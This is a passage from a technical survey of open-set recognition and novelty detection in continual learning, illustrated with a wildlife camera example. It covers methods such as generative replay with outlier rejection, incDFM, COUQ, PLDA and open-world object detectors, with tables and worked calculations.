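Uncertainty can still help detect new concepts. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) measures how much predictions change when the network's parameters change slightly, and finds that this separates many known inputs from unknown ones. Their scores overlap when the unknown inputs closely resemble a known class, as a raccoon dog resembles a fox. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) proposes a finer measure of disagreement but warns that no such score is a universally reliable detector.

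### A boundary around the known data

Aldomà and colleagues conclude that a model must also represent how plausible an input is in the first place, and not only how likely each label is given the input. Mundt, Majumder and colleagues (2019), in *Unified Probabilistic Deep Continual Learning through Generative Replay and Open Set Recognition*, had already built a continual learner along these lines. It has three parts. An encoder turns a picture x into a short list of numbers z, its latent code (60 numbers in their experiments). A linear classifier predicts the label y from z, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the picture from z. Training maximises

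average of [log p(x | z) + log p(y | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder gives for x, and p(z) is a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards good reconstructions and the second rewards correct labels. The KL term measures how far the distribution of codes is from p(z), and β, which is set to 0.1, controls the weight of that term.

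After training, they fit a Weibull curve for each class, as OpenMax does, but use latent codes instead of logits. A new picture gets one Weibull value per class, and the smallest is its outlier probability. If a raccoon dog gets 0.97 for fox, 1 for badger and 1 for deer, its outlier probability is 0.97, so a threshold of 0.95 rejects it. A fox with values of 0.20, 1 and 1 passes.

Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, compared this boundary with a threshold on entropy. For networks trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the table shows the share of unfamiliar pictures that the network rejected when the threshold was set to accept 95% of known ones.

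| Network | Handwritten digits: entropy | Handwritten digits: boundary | House numbers: entropy | House numbers: boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 38.4% | 63.3% | 18.2% | 30.7% |
| Encoder and classifier | 50.5% | 67.4% | 28.8% | 32.1% |
| Encoder and classifier, 50 dropout passes | 92.0% | 95.2% | 48.2% | 58.7% |
| Encoder, classifier and decoder | 54.6% | 91.1% | 38.9% | 88.8% |
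| Encoder, classifier and decoder, 50 dropout passes | 84.3% | 95.1% | 50.0% | 94.5% |

Entropy never rejected more than half of the house numbers, even with 50 dropout passes. The boundary rejected nearly all of them, but only when the network had a decoder. This may be because a network that has to reconstruct its pictures must keep information that a classifier alone could discard. Mundt and colleagues say the boundary beat entropy in all cases, but their figures include a few exceptions. For example, when they trained an ordinary classifier on digits, entropy rejected 91.1% of CIFAR-10 photographs and the boundary rejected 87.6%.

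These results predate the energy score, and the comparison does not include the highest logit. The unfamiliar pictures were also very different from the training data, as clothing is from house numbers. The experiments did not test similar-looking classes, such as a fox and a raccoon dog.

Placing the boundary around the codes of known classes matters. In the continual-learning paper, Mundt and colleagues also tried using reconstruction error to detect unfamiliar pictures. With this method, a model trained on clothing rejected 98.6% of house numbers but only 0.6% of handwritten digits, a smaller share than the 5.5% of clothing pictures it rejected by mistake. Digits are simple shapes on a plain background, so they are easy to reconstruct. The boundary around the codes rejected 96.2% of the digits.

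Li and colleagues doubt that modelling the known data can work in general for detecting unseen classes, because the density of known data at a point gives no information about the density of unseen data there. In one of their tests, a Gaussian model of ImageNet features got better at detecting unseen classes as its fit to the known ones got worse. So a model that fits foxes, badgers and deer well may still be poor at detecting raccoon dogs.

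### Discarding bad replay samples

The same boundary helps reduce forgetting. In generative replay, the model draws a random code from the bell curve, decodes it into a picture and labels the picture with its own classifier. Some codes fall where there are no codes from real pictures. Such a code may produce a blur between a fox and a badger, which the classifier still labels. Training on these pictures introduces errors, which the model carries into the next round of replay.

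Mundt and colleagues discard any code with an outlier probability above 0.01 before decoding it. This adds little computation, since most of the computation happens in the decoder, which runs only on the accepted codes. They tested the method on three datasets, each with ten classes that arrived two at a time. One of these, AudioMNIST, contains recordings of spoken digits converted to images. The table shows the final accuracy over all ten classes.

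| Training method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | AudioMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative replay, all samples | 64.3% | 58.8% | 81.5% |
| Generative replay, outliers discarded | 93.2% | 69.9% | 87.7% |
| Separate generator and classifier | 96.6% | 63.2% | 47.4% |
| All real data so far (upper target) | 99.3% | 89.2% | 97.9% |

Discarding outliers helped on all three datasets, although separate networks did better on MNIST. The learner stores no old pictures, which is an advantage over nearest-neighbour scores. But after the first task, it has to fit the boundaries of old classes to pictures it generated itself, so any drift in those pictures moves the boundaries. The rejection rates for unfamiliar data don't measure the effect of this drift, because Mundt and colleagues recorded them after training on a single dataset.

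### Combining the signals

Recent systems combine uncertainty with a measure of where the known data lie. *PRISM-AMC* recommends adding the distance to known classes because dropout missed some signal types. *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for Open-World Intent Discovery Under an evolving Label Space* (2026) describes a system that learns to recognise the purpose of users' messages. The system treats a message as possibly novel only if the classifier's highest probability is low, the message's latent code is uncertain, and the code lies in a region with few known messages. It leaves unclear cases unassigned.

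Requiring all three signals keeps known messages out of new classes, which matters if the system trains on whatever it finds. But a novel message that the classifier labels with high confidence fails the first test, no matter how far its code lies from the known data. Accepting any one signal would catch it but would cause more false alarms.

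## Novelty detection: separating learned from novel concepts

After a month, the wildlife camera holds a thousand unlabelled pictures. Most show foxes, badgers and deer, though in poses and weather missing from the software's training data. Some show raccoon dogs. The new fox pictures can improve the fox class and the raccoon dog pictures can start a new class, but the software has to tell them apart first.

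Rios, Sydir and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Continual Open-World Learning*, write the problem as

U(t) = U_old(t) ∪ U_new(t)

U(t) is the pool of unlabelled inputs that arrives with task t. It consists of U_old(t), which holds new examples of classes from earlier tasks, and U_new(t), which holds examples of classes that first appear in task t. The learner receives only the mixture, so it has to separate the two parts and then learn from each.

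An open-set classifier judges each picture on its own, but the software here has a whole pool of pictures to compare. If forty unfamiliar pictures resemble each other, they probably show something new. The detector also has to change as the software learns. Once the software has learned raccoon dogs, the detector should stop flagging them but keep flagging wild boars, which the software hasn't learned yet.

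Novelty is relative to what a particular system has learned so far. *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes absolute novelty, something the system has never encountered, from contextual novelty, a known thing in an unlikely place, such as a deer in a crowded city street. The system may need to pay attention to the deer, but it doesn't need to learn a new class for it.

### The oracle

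Much continual-learning research avoided having to separate learned from novel concepts by assuming an oracle, a person or procedure that is always right. Rios and colleagues describe this oracle as both picking out the novel inputs and labelling them. In Split CIFAR-100, for instance, each task contains only ten new classes, all correctly labelled. This assumption helped early work because any loss of accuracy then came from the learning and not from faulty detection, but the owner of a camera has no such oracle.

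Methods that need fewer labels often accept unlabelled data but still expect all of it to come from new classes. When Rios and colleagues mixed old classes into the unlabelled data, CCIC, one such method, reached an average accuracy of 58.0% on classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, compared with 92.4% for an oracle-trained classifier. Research on category discovery, which sorts unlabelled data into new classes, began with the same restriction. According to *Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels* (2025), the later "generalized" form allows old and new classes together.

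A detector can also look far better than it is when an oracle gives it the task number of each input. *incDFM* (Rios, Ahuja and colleagues) trained models on eight image collections in sequence, including flowers, birds and cars, and measured how well the softmax score recognised each new collection. The AUROC was 99.9% when the model received task numbers and 69.4% when it did not. The paper points out that the task number of an unlabelled input already reveals whether it is novel. A year earlier, *Continual Novelty Detection* (Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2021) compared existing detectors on continual learners, but its best results also relied on task numbers.

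### Open world recognition

Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, gave the first formal definition of a system that detects new classes and also learns them. Such a system combines:

1. An open-set classifier for the classes known at time t, with a novelty detector that can answer "unknown". The region that each class claims must have a limited open space risk.
2. A labelling process for the unknown inputs. If it finds m new classes, the list of known classes grows by m.
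3. An incremental learning function, which adds m new recognition functions to the existing ones.

Bendale and Boult wanted all of this to run automatically eventually, but they left the labelling to people.

Their own algorithm, Nearest Non-Outlier, extends the nearest-class-mean classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest class average. For each class i it computes

f_i(x) = C · (1 − ‖Wᵀx − Wᵀμ_i‖ / τ)

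Here x is the input's feature vector, μ_i is the mean of class i, and W is a matrix that rescales the features so that images of the same class lie close together. C is a positive constant shared by all classes, so it doesn't affect the decision. The function is positive only within a distance τ of the class mean. If it is positive for no class, the method labels the input "unknown". Otherwise, it assigns the input to the nearest class.

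Suppose τ is 2 and the rescaled means are (1, 1) for fox, (5, 1) for badger and (3, 6) for deer. A raccoon dog at (1, 4) is 3 from the fox mean, 2.83 from the deer mean and 5 from the badger mean, so the system rejects it. A person labels this picture and others like it, and the system stores their mean, say (1, 4.2), as a fourth class. The next raccoon dog, at (1.3, 3.8), is only 0.5 from that mean, so the system recognises it.

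The update doesn't change the three old means, but the system can now assign some pictures of old classes to the new one. An unusual fox at (1, 2.7) is 1.7 from the fox mean, so the system called it a fox before the update. It is 1.5 from the new raccoon dog mean, so the system now calls it a raccoon dog.

The older nearest-mean classifier turns distances into probabilities with softmax, so an input far from every mean can still get a high probability. Bendale and Boult found that thresholding these probabilities helped little.

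In the largest test, on ImageNet, the system learned W from 200 classes and then added 300 more by storing their means. It was tested on images from these 500 classes and 500 unseen ones. Nearest Non-Outlier improved on the nearest-mean classifier by almost 74%, and did about as well as that classifier does when the test contains no unseen classes. But the labelled images for the new classes came from the dataset, not from the system's own rejections, so detection errors could not affect learning. W and τ also stayed fixed, and a W learned from foxes, badgers and deer may discard the features that distinguish a raccoon dog from them.

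### How errors spread

When a system learns from its own detections, its errors end up in its training data. Suppose 200 of the camera's 1,000 pictures show raccoon dogs, and the detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other pictures. It then passes on 190 pictures of raccoon dogs and 80 of known animals, so about 30% of the "novel" pictures show animals the software already knew.

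If raccoon dogs average 0 and foxes average 10 on a single feature, and all 80 wrongly flagged pictures are ordinary foxes, the stored raccoon dog mean is 800/270, or about 3, instead of 0. The boundary halfway between the two means moves from 5 to about 6.5, so the software now classifies foxes between those values as raccoon dogs. Next month it may add such foxes to the raccoon dog class, which moves the mean again.

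The ten missed raccoon dogs do less damage. If the software uses every unflagged picture to update its known classes, they make up 10 of those 730 pictures, or 1.4%. The rarer the new species, the larger the share of flagged pictures that are false alarms. With only 20 raccoon dogs among the 1,000 pictures, that share would be 84%.

When several new classes appear at once, the software can make another kind of error by correctly flagging a wild boar as novel but then grouping it with raccoon dogs, another new class.

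Rios, Ahuja and colleagues measured how errors spread by updating each detector in two ways, once with the truly novel images and once with the images it had flagged as novel. One new class arrived at a time, among unlabelled images of old classes. The table shows AUROC in per cent, averaged over the tasks. The CIFAR-100 images are grouped into twenty broad classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, true novelties | CIFAR-10, own detections | CIFAR-100, true novelties | CIFAR-100, own detections |
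|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 73.8 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
| Generalised ODIN | 87.3 | 81.6 | 69.5 | 56.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 75.8 | 75.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| DFM (single round) | 83.0 | 74.0 | 65.2 | 63.8 |
| incDFM (several rounds) | 98.2 | 98.2 | 96.1 | 95.9 |

Softmax and ODIN, the scores that depend on a continually retrained classifier, lost the most performance on CIFAR-100. (Another summary in the same paper gives 56.4% instead of 45.7% for softmax, which would halve its drop.) The Mahalanobis score lost almost no performance, but it was a weak detector to begin with.

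incDFM avoids most of the damage by accepting novel images in small batches, the most certain first, and refitting its model of the new class after each batch. DFM uses the same kind of score but accepts everything above a threshold in one step. The approach also held up better when old images outnumbered new ones. Rios and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when many flagged images are false alarms. As the mixture went from equal numbers to four old images for each new one, incDFM fell from 98.2% to 95.0% and ODIN fell from 79.7% to 45.1%.

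A classifier trained on incDFM's detections is reported to come very close to one trained on the true novelties on all datasets. The reported figures support this for three datasets, where the gap in final accuracy was 2 to 2.5 points, but not for the fourth, where it was 10.7 points.

### COUQ: distance to the old over distance to the new

incDFM gives everything it flags in a task the same new label. This is correct if only raccoon dogs are new, but if wild boars arrive in the same month, it merges the two. COUQ (short for continual open-world uncertainty quantification), the method in the 2024 paper by Rios, Sydir and colleagues, extends the idea to any number of new classes.

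Both methods measure the distance between an input and a class by the feature reconstruction error:

FRE_m(u) = ‖u − T_m†(T_m(u))‖

Here u is the feature vector that a frozen, pretrained network computes for the input. T_m is a principal component analysis fitted to class m, which finds the directions in which that class's features vary most and describes any vector by its position along those directions only. T_m† turns this description back into a full vector, and the error is the difference between that vector and u.

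Suppose the features of foxes vary along the first of two axes and stay near zero on the second. The analysis keeps the first coordinate and drops the second, so a fox at (5, 0.5) has an error of 0.5 and a raccoon dog at (1, 4) has an error of 4. Each class has its own T_m, so adding a class doesn't change the existing T_m.

An input at (1000, 0.5) also has an error of only 0.5, though it is far from every fox. The region with a small error is unbounded, like the slab of the 1-vs-set machine. This may matter little in practice. Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, argue that networks that normalise their features can only produce bounded features, and that overlap between the features of known and unknown classes is at least as big a problem as inputs far from the data.

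COUQ processes each pool in a loop:

1. It scores every input by its distance to the nearest old class, S⁰(u) = min_j FRE_j(u). A high score suggests a novel input.
2. It sorts the highest-scoring inputs into supposed new classes. One version does this by clustering. The other asks people to label a few of the inputs and trains a small classifier on the answers.
3. It fits a principal component analysis to each supposed new class.
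4. It scores every input again, using the supposed new class m to which step 2 assigns it: S(u) = min_j FRE_j(u) / FRE_m(u).
5. In each supposed class, it accepts the top 20% of inputs and gives them that class as a pseudo-label, meaning a label that the system assigns itself. If people are available, it also asks them about the most ambiguous inputs until a small budget runs out.
6. It refits the new classes with everything gathered so far and returns to step 4.

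The ratio in step 4 compares two explanations of the same picture. Take three pictures, each with a distance to the nearest old class and a distance to the supposed new one:

| Distance to nearest old class | Distance to supposed new class | Ratio | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 3 | Novel |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | Old |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | Ambiguous |

The first score, from step 1, would have ranked these pictures in the same order. The ratio helps with a picture such as a blurred fox. Because the blur distorts its features, it may be at a distance of 6 from the fox class and 9 from the supposed raccoon dog class. Its first score is then 6, as high as the clearly novel picture's, but its ratio is only 0.67.

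*CONCLAD* (Rios, Ndiour and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on a nearly identical method, gives the details of the loop. It stops when no remaining input scores more than two standard deviations above the average of a set of known inputs. The ambiguity of an input with score S is 1 / (S − T)², where T is this limit. If T is 1.2, the three pictures in the table have ambiguities of 0.3, 1.1 and 25, so a person would see the third first. When the loop ends, the system stores the analyses of the new classes and treats those classes as old from then on.

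### What the COUQ tests found

Rios, Sydir and colleagues tested COUQ on five datasets: fifty classes from ImageNet-21K, satellite images (EuroSAT), twenty plant species, the twenty broad classes of CIFAR-100, and scenes from the Places collection. Each task introduced two to five new classes, and images of old classes outnumbered images of new ones two to one. The version that uses labels could request them for 1.25% of the images. The first five columns show AUROC in per cent with ResNet-50 features, averaged over tasks. The last column averages over the five datasets and three networks.

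| Method | ImageNet-21K | EuroSAT | Plants | CIFAR-100 | Places | All networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COUQ, few labels | 98.0 | 99.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 84.7 |
| COUQ, no labels | 93.9 | 96.7 | 81.3 | 81.5 | 77.4 | 79.1 |
| incDFM | 77.3 | 81.8 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| DFM | 79.0 | 82.2 | 67.4 | 73.5 | 68.4 | 71.3 |
| Entropy, few labels | 65.0 | 77.4 | 58.2 | 61.2 | 57.5 | 58.2 |

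incDFM lost its lead over DFM here because it lumps the new classes together. Entropy, computed from a classifier that stores and replays old examples, did little better than chance even though it had the same label budget as COUQ.

COUQ without labels did not always perform best. With one transformer as the feature extractor, incDFM beat it on EuroSAT (91.9% against 86.3%) and DFM beat it narrowly on plants. The unlabeled version of COUQ had an AUROC of only 64.0% and 61.1% on plants with the two transformers. The loop cannot overcome the limit set by the quality of the frozen features.

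The researchers also tested COUQ with parts removed, using the ResNet-50 features and the label budget. The full method averaged 88.2%. Replacing the loop with a single pass gave 80.0%, and using human labels without pseudo-labels gave 77.5%. Asking people to label the most clearly novel images gave 83.3%, less than labelling random ones (86.3%), probably because confirming an obvious raccoon dog adds little. When people labelled every image that COUQ classified as novel with high confidence, the average rose only from 88.2% to 90.4%.

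Even with detection this good, the final classifier had an average accuracy of 65.7% across all datasets and networks, compared with 77.0% for one trained with an oracle that labelled everything.

All three methods by this group assume that old classes keep their appearance, and infrared pictures of foxes break that assumption. These pictures are far from the daylight fox class and close to each other, so the loop would probably fit a new class to them, and its confidence would increase with each round. Rios and colleagues list handling new classes together with changed old ones as an open problem.

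*ACORN-IDS* (2026) describes a detector of attacks on computer networks that also measures novelty with principal component analysis and assigns pseudo-labels. The detector starts from a small set of traffic known to be harmless, a trusted reference that is missing when a camera collects only unlabelled pictures.

### Does separation need people?

Kim and colleagues argue that a system generally cannot do this alone, because without people it has no way to obtain labels for novel classes or verify its detections, and any error will carry over into what it learns. They add that the choice of classes is partly subjective, since whether to label a dog "dog" or by its breed depends on what the labels are for.

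Separating novel concepts from learned ones is subjective, as naming them is. Whether an arctic fox is novel depends on whether the camera's owner used "fox" to mean only red foxes or any fox, which analyzing the pictures can't determine.

In the SOLA framework of Liu and colleagues, the system decides when to learn, without help from engineers. Their example is a robot that greets hotel guests. When it sees an unfamiliar guest, it asks for the guest's name, takes some pictures, labels them with the name, and learns to recognise the guest, so the labels still come from people.

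SOLA adds steps to plain novelty detection. A robot using it first characterises what it sees, since a new guest, a delivery driver and a dog call for different responses. It then checks whether the novelty matters for its task and weighs the risk of a wrong response. A wildlife camera built this way would ignore a hiker, who is novel but irrelevant to its task.

Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, implement detection, labelling and learning in *Learning After Model Deployment*. Their system, PLDA, is similar in design to Nearest Non-Outlier, with a stored mean for each class and features from a frozen network. A person labels each input it flags, and PLDA updates the mean of the labelled class only if that class is not one of the original ones. In the example with 270 flagged pictures, a person would label 80 known animals unnecessarily, but none of them would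 end up in the raccoon dog class.

This protects the system only from false alarms, because the ten raccoon dogs that the detector missed never reach the person. PLDA reduces such misses by treating a new class as novel until it has about thirty labelled examples, and flagging anything close to the class's provisional mean. This rule raised the average F-score for detection on three image datasets from 76.1% to 78.7%.

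PLDA's final accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 89.6% for a network trained on all the data at once. It also beat seven online continual-learning methods, even though Kaymak and colleagues gave those methods perfect novelty detection. The conditions were favourable, however, because half of the classes in the stream were new and the researchers chose a detection threshold that made precision and recall on novel inputs similar, which requires knowing which inputs are novel. An F-score of 79% with similar precision and recall means that roughly one in five questions is unnecessary and one in five novel inputs goes unnoticed.

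Jafarzadeh and colleagues, from the laboratory that first defined open world recognition, disagree. They argue that a robot or self-driving car may meet new kinds of objects and must learn to recognise them again, even if it never learns their names. A camera could likewise keep a class called "unknown animal 1".

One proposal uses a novelty manager instead of a person. The manager holds flagged inputs in a buffer until there are enough, sends them to be grouped, and checks the quality of each group. Good groups become classes, and the others return to the buffer or are discarded. In ImageNet-scale tests, systems with this kind of management did significantly better than ones that simply chained standard components.

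Other methods try to correct errors after making them. *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) describes a system that clusters the unlabelled data into provisional new classes, then compares every input with the old and provisional classes and returns it to an old class if that is closer. In the one-feature example, the contaminated raccoon dog mean is about 3, so a fox at 10 would return to the fox class, and the raccoon dog mean would move back towards 0. But the foxes a detector flags are rarely average. An unusual fox at 5 would stay with the raccoon dogs, so the correction is weakest for the pictures most likely to need it.

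*Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) tested a system that identifies plant diseases by smell, using an electronic nose. The system quarantined every flagged sample, deliberately including false alarms, and turned the first twenty into a new class. It then recognised an average of 98.2% of further samples of the new disease, but only 76% of the simulations triggered a new class. Automatic separation can therefore work when the novel samples are distinct and come often enough.

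The COUQ results suggest that the two positions differ less than they seem to. Labels for 1.25% of the images raised the average AUROC from 79.1% to 84.7%, and with the ResNet-50 features, labels for all the confidently novel images added only about two points more. Labeling a few well-chosen images seems to provide most of the help people can give in separating novel from learned concepts, but it doesn't settle what should count as a class.

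That conclusion comes from pools in which a third of the images were novel, and even in the hardest incDFM test a fifth were. In the earlier FPR95 example, only 7 of the 57 flagged pictures showed raccoon dogs. A budget of 1.25% of all 1,010 pictures would allow labels for twelve. Twelve pictures chosen at random from those flagged would include one or two of raccoon dogs, too few to model a new class. It would be easier for the camera's owner to look at all 57.

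## Learning from each part: updating known concepts and adding new ones

The detector splits the camera's pictures into a group that probably shows foxes, badgers and deer and a group that probably shows something new. The software can use the first group to update its existing classes. The second group needs labels, from people or from clustering, before the software can learn new classes from it.

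### Updating the known classes

More fox pictures help most when foxes start to look different. Suppose a single feature averaged 10 for foxes in September, and the software accepts anything within 3 of the stored average. As the foxes' coats thicken, the true average rises by 1 each month, and every fox stays within 1 of it. By January the foxes lie between 13 and 15, so software that kept the September average rejects nearly all of them. If the software instead replaces the stored average each month with the average of the foxes it just accepted, it starts January with an average of 13 and accepts anything from 10 to 16, which includes every fox.

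This works only for gradual change. If the camera switches to infrared and the foxes jump to 20 overnight, the software accepts none of them, so the infrared pictures needed to update the fox class are never added to it. Detectors are also less reliable after such a change. Xiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHAIV*, trained models on colour satellite images and tested how well they detected unseen classes that resembled the known ones. The highest softmax probability had an AUROC of 88.4% on colour satellite images, 61.5% on infrared images and 54.4% on aerial ones. The Mahalanobis score did better on infrared images, at 83.6%, but worse on aerial ones, at 48.8%.

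Old classes can also return after an absence. Badgers are much less active in winter, and the software may learn raccoon dogs and wild boars before badgers reappear in spring. The new badger pictures then act like a replay buffer without requiring stored images, provided the software still recognises badgers.

Methods differ in how they use such pictures. *Happy* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) recomputes the average and spread of every class, old and new, after each session, using the pictures the model assigned to that class. The descriptions can then follow gradual change, but a raccoon dog mislabelled as a fox also affects the description of foxes. VB-CGCD, from *Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, leaves its descriptions of old classes unchanged and tries to keep old-class pictures out of the new classes. This protects the old descriptions from wrong labels but prevents them from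 adapting when an animal's coat changes.

Wrong pseudo-labels do lasting harm because a learner without its old data cannot go back and correct them. Xiong, Lai and Wang (2026), in *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, therefore avoid choosing a label for unclear pictures. Suppose the model gives a picture a 45% probability of being a fox, 42% of being a raccoon dog, 10% of being a badger and 3% of being a deer. The gap between the top two is 7% of the smaller one, below the method's threshold of 15%, so the picture counts as confusing. The method gives it a temporary "virtual" category and trains with the loss

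log Σ exp(z_i − z_v)

Here z_v is the logit of the virtual category, and the sum runs over all classes except the candidates, fox and raccoon dog. The model therefore learns from the picture that the animal is neither a badger nor a deer, without being forced to choose between fox and raccoon dog. The virtual category alone raised average accuracy on CIFAR-100 only from 69.0% to 70.0%, and on TinyImageNet accuracy fell from 63.2% to 63.1%.

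### Open-world object detection

In object detection, people can supply the labels for new classes. An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names its class. People label only the known classes in its training pictures, so if foxes are a known class and boars are not, a boar behind a fox has no box. Ordinary training treats every unlabelled region as background, which teaches the detector to ignore boars.

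*Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) applied the cycle of open world recognition to object detection. In addition to detecting known classes, the detector draws boxes around objects of unseen classes and labels them "unknown". A person then picks the classes of interest among them and provides labelled examples, and the detector learns these classes without retraining on the whole dataset.

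Their system, ORE, extends Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. The first stage proposes regions that might contain an object of any class, and the second classifies the object and adjusts the box. From the proposed regions that overlap no labelled object, ORE selects those most likely to contain an object and uses them as training examples of "unknown".

ORE also keeps an average feature vector, or prototype, for each known class and one for "unknown". A loss term draws each object's features towards its own prototype and pushes them away from any other prototype closer than a margin Δ. If Δ is 10 and a fox lies at distances of 2 from the fox prototype, 7 from the badger prototype and 12 from the deer prototype, these three prototypes contribute 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 to the loss. Because the features change during training, ORE regularly replaces each prototype with a weighted average of its old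 value and a newly computed one.

To label an object in a new picture, ORE computes the object's energy, which is also used as an out-of-distribution score. It has already fitted one Weibull curve to the energies of known objects and another to those of unknown objects, and it labels the object "unknown" if the curve for unknown objects is higher at that energy. After people label new classes, ORE trains on them and then fine-tunes on a stored set with at least 50 examples of every class.

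Fitting the second Weibull curve requires labelled examples of unknown objects, which an open-set system should not have. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) also reports that ORE kept training on these examples. Without that extra training, its mean average precision on known classes was 54.0% instead of 58.5%, and it mislabelled many known objects as unknown. (Mean average precision, or mAP, summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are right, averaged over classes.)

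### Three measures of unknown objects

Researchers mainly use three numbers to describe how a detector handles unknown objects:

- Unknown recall is the share of unknown objects that get a matching box labelled "unknown". A box matches if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together.
- Absolute open-set error is the number of unknown objects that the detector labels as a known class.
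- Wilderness impact measures how much unknown objects reduce the precision of the known classes. Precision is the share of boxes with a known label that are correct. Wilderness impact is the precision without unknown objects in the test, divided by the precision with them, minus 1. Joseph and colleagues measure it at the confidence threshold where the detector finds 80% of known objects.

Suppose a test has 20 raccoon dogs and boars, all unknown to the detector. The detector labels 6 of them "unknown", labels 10 of them "fox" and draws no box around the other 4. Its unknown recall is 30% and its absolute open-set error is 10. Suppose it also draws 90 boxes on pictures of known animals and 81 of them are correct, a precision of 90%. Including the 10 wrong "fox" boxes, 81 of 100 boxes are correct, which lowers precision to 81%. The wilderness impact is therefore 0.90/0.81 − 1, or about 0.11.

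The measures need to be read together. A detector that drew no boxes around unknown objects would have an absolute open-set error of 0 and a wilderness impact of 0, but an unknown recall of 0%. Unknown recall does not penalise boxes labelled "unknown" around tree stumps or patches of grass.

### From ORE to the detectors of 2026

Joseph and colleagues tested ORE on 80 everyday classes from two standard photograph collections, Pascal VOC and COCO, taught in four tasks of 20 classes each. The table shows results after the first task. The oracle detector also trained with labels for the unknown classes.

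| Detector | Wilderness impact | Absolute open-set error | mAP on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.070 | 13,396 | 56.2% |
| ORE | 0.022 | 8,234 | 56.3% |
| Oracle | 0.020 | 7,080 | 57.8% |

After the second task, the mAP of plain Faster R-CNN on the first 20 classes fell from 56.2% to 4.1%. Fine-tuning on stored examples brought it back up to 51.1%, and ORE reached 52.4%. With 100 stored examples per class instead of 50, ORE's mAP on the old classes stayed about the same, but its open-set errors rose from 7,772 to 11,065.

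Despite these results, ORE was very poor at finding unknown objects. *REAL-OW* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists its unknown recall as 4.9%, 2.9% and 3.9% after the first three tasks. A person checking its "unknown" boxes would have missed almost every object worth labelling. The benchmark did not penalise this, because the labels for each new task came from the dataset and covered objects that ORE had never flagged.

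Unlabelled regions can contain old classes as well as unseen ones. In a task that teaches wild boars, people label only the boars, so a fox in the same picture, learned in an earlier task, counts as background, and the detector learns to ignore foxes. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (Pershouse, Dayoub and colleagues, 2023) presents OW-RCNN, which uses its existing model to find likely foxes and leaves those regions out of the training loss. It doesn't label them as foxes, because the labels might be wrong. The system raised unknown recall by 16 to 21 points over earlier detectors and cut open-set errors by up to 52%.

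Later work has sought better training examples of unknown objects. Heo, Park and Park (2026), in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection*, note that self-labelling often mislabels parts of known objects or plain background as unknown objects. Their detector, DEUS, reserves one set of fixed directions in feature space for known objects and another for unknown ones. Training moves each kind of object towards its own set and background towards the boundary between them.

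REAL-OW stores no old pictures, which matters where privacy rules forbid keeping them. It freezes a pretrained detector and trains small added matrices, called adapters. All tasks share one group of adapters, and each new task also gets its own group. Zhang and colleagues report that it detects both known classes and unknown objects better than the replay-based detectors they compared it with.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) traced the unknown objects through an existing detector and found that 61% of them already had a well-placed box labelled "unknown". The detector discarded those boxes at the last step because it keeps only the highest-scoring ones, and background regions scored higher. Their own detector, NEST, adds a component that predicts how well each box fits an object of any class, and it keeps the boxes with the best predicted fit.

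Across three benchmarks, NEST found 29.8% to 43.5% of unknown objects (its unknown recall), compared with 13.2% to 31.9% for the strongest earlier detector in each task. The gain ranged from about one percentage point (29.8% against 28.7%) to 28 points (42.5% against 14.4%). Part of the gain came from labeling more of the 100 boxes allowed per image as unknown. With the same number of "unknown" boxes as each earlier detector, NEST still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects. Its mAP on known classes was at most 3.3 points below the best result.

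### Discovering classes without labels

When nobody is available to label the novel pictures, a system has to group them itself. Three research tasks describe this problem, and they differ in what the unlabelled pictures contain and when they arrive:

- In novel category discovery, the system has labelled pictures of known classes and unlabelled pictures that all show new classes. It uses what it learned from the known classes to group the new ones.
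- In generalised category discovery, the unlabelled pictures show both known and new classes, so the system also has to recognise the known ones.
- In continual generalised category discovery, mixed sets of unlabelled pictures arrive one after another, and the system no longer has the earlier pictures. Classes that it discovered in one session count as old in the next.

The system first needs the number of new classes. Many experiments provide it. A common way to estimate it is to try several numbers of clusters and compare their silhouette scores. A picture's silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to the other pictures in its cluster and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. For a = 1 and b = 4, the score is 0.75. The system then uses the number of clusters with the highest average score.

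Next, the system adds the new classes to its classifier. Happy groups all the pictures in a session, from both old and new classes, into as many clusters as there are classes. It then compares each cluster's centre with the classifier's weights for the old classes, and the centres least similar to any old class become the starting weights for the new classes. Suppose there are three old classes and two new ones, and the centres' highest similarities to any old class are 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.30. The centres with similarities of 0.40 and 0.30 become the starting weights for the two new classes.

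The classifier will still tend to put new animals into old classes, because it learned the original ones from correct labels and is more confident about them. In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, SimGCD, a method designed for a single session, reached 86.4% on old classes but only 8.0% on new ones after one session on CIFAR-100. Happy counters this with the loss term

p_old log p_old + p_new log p_new

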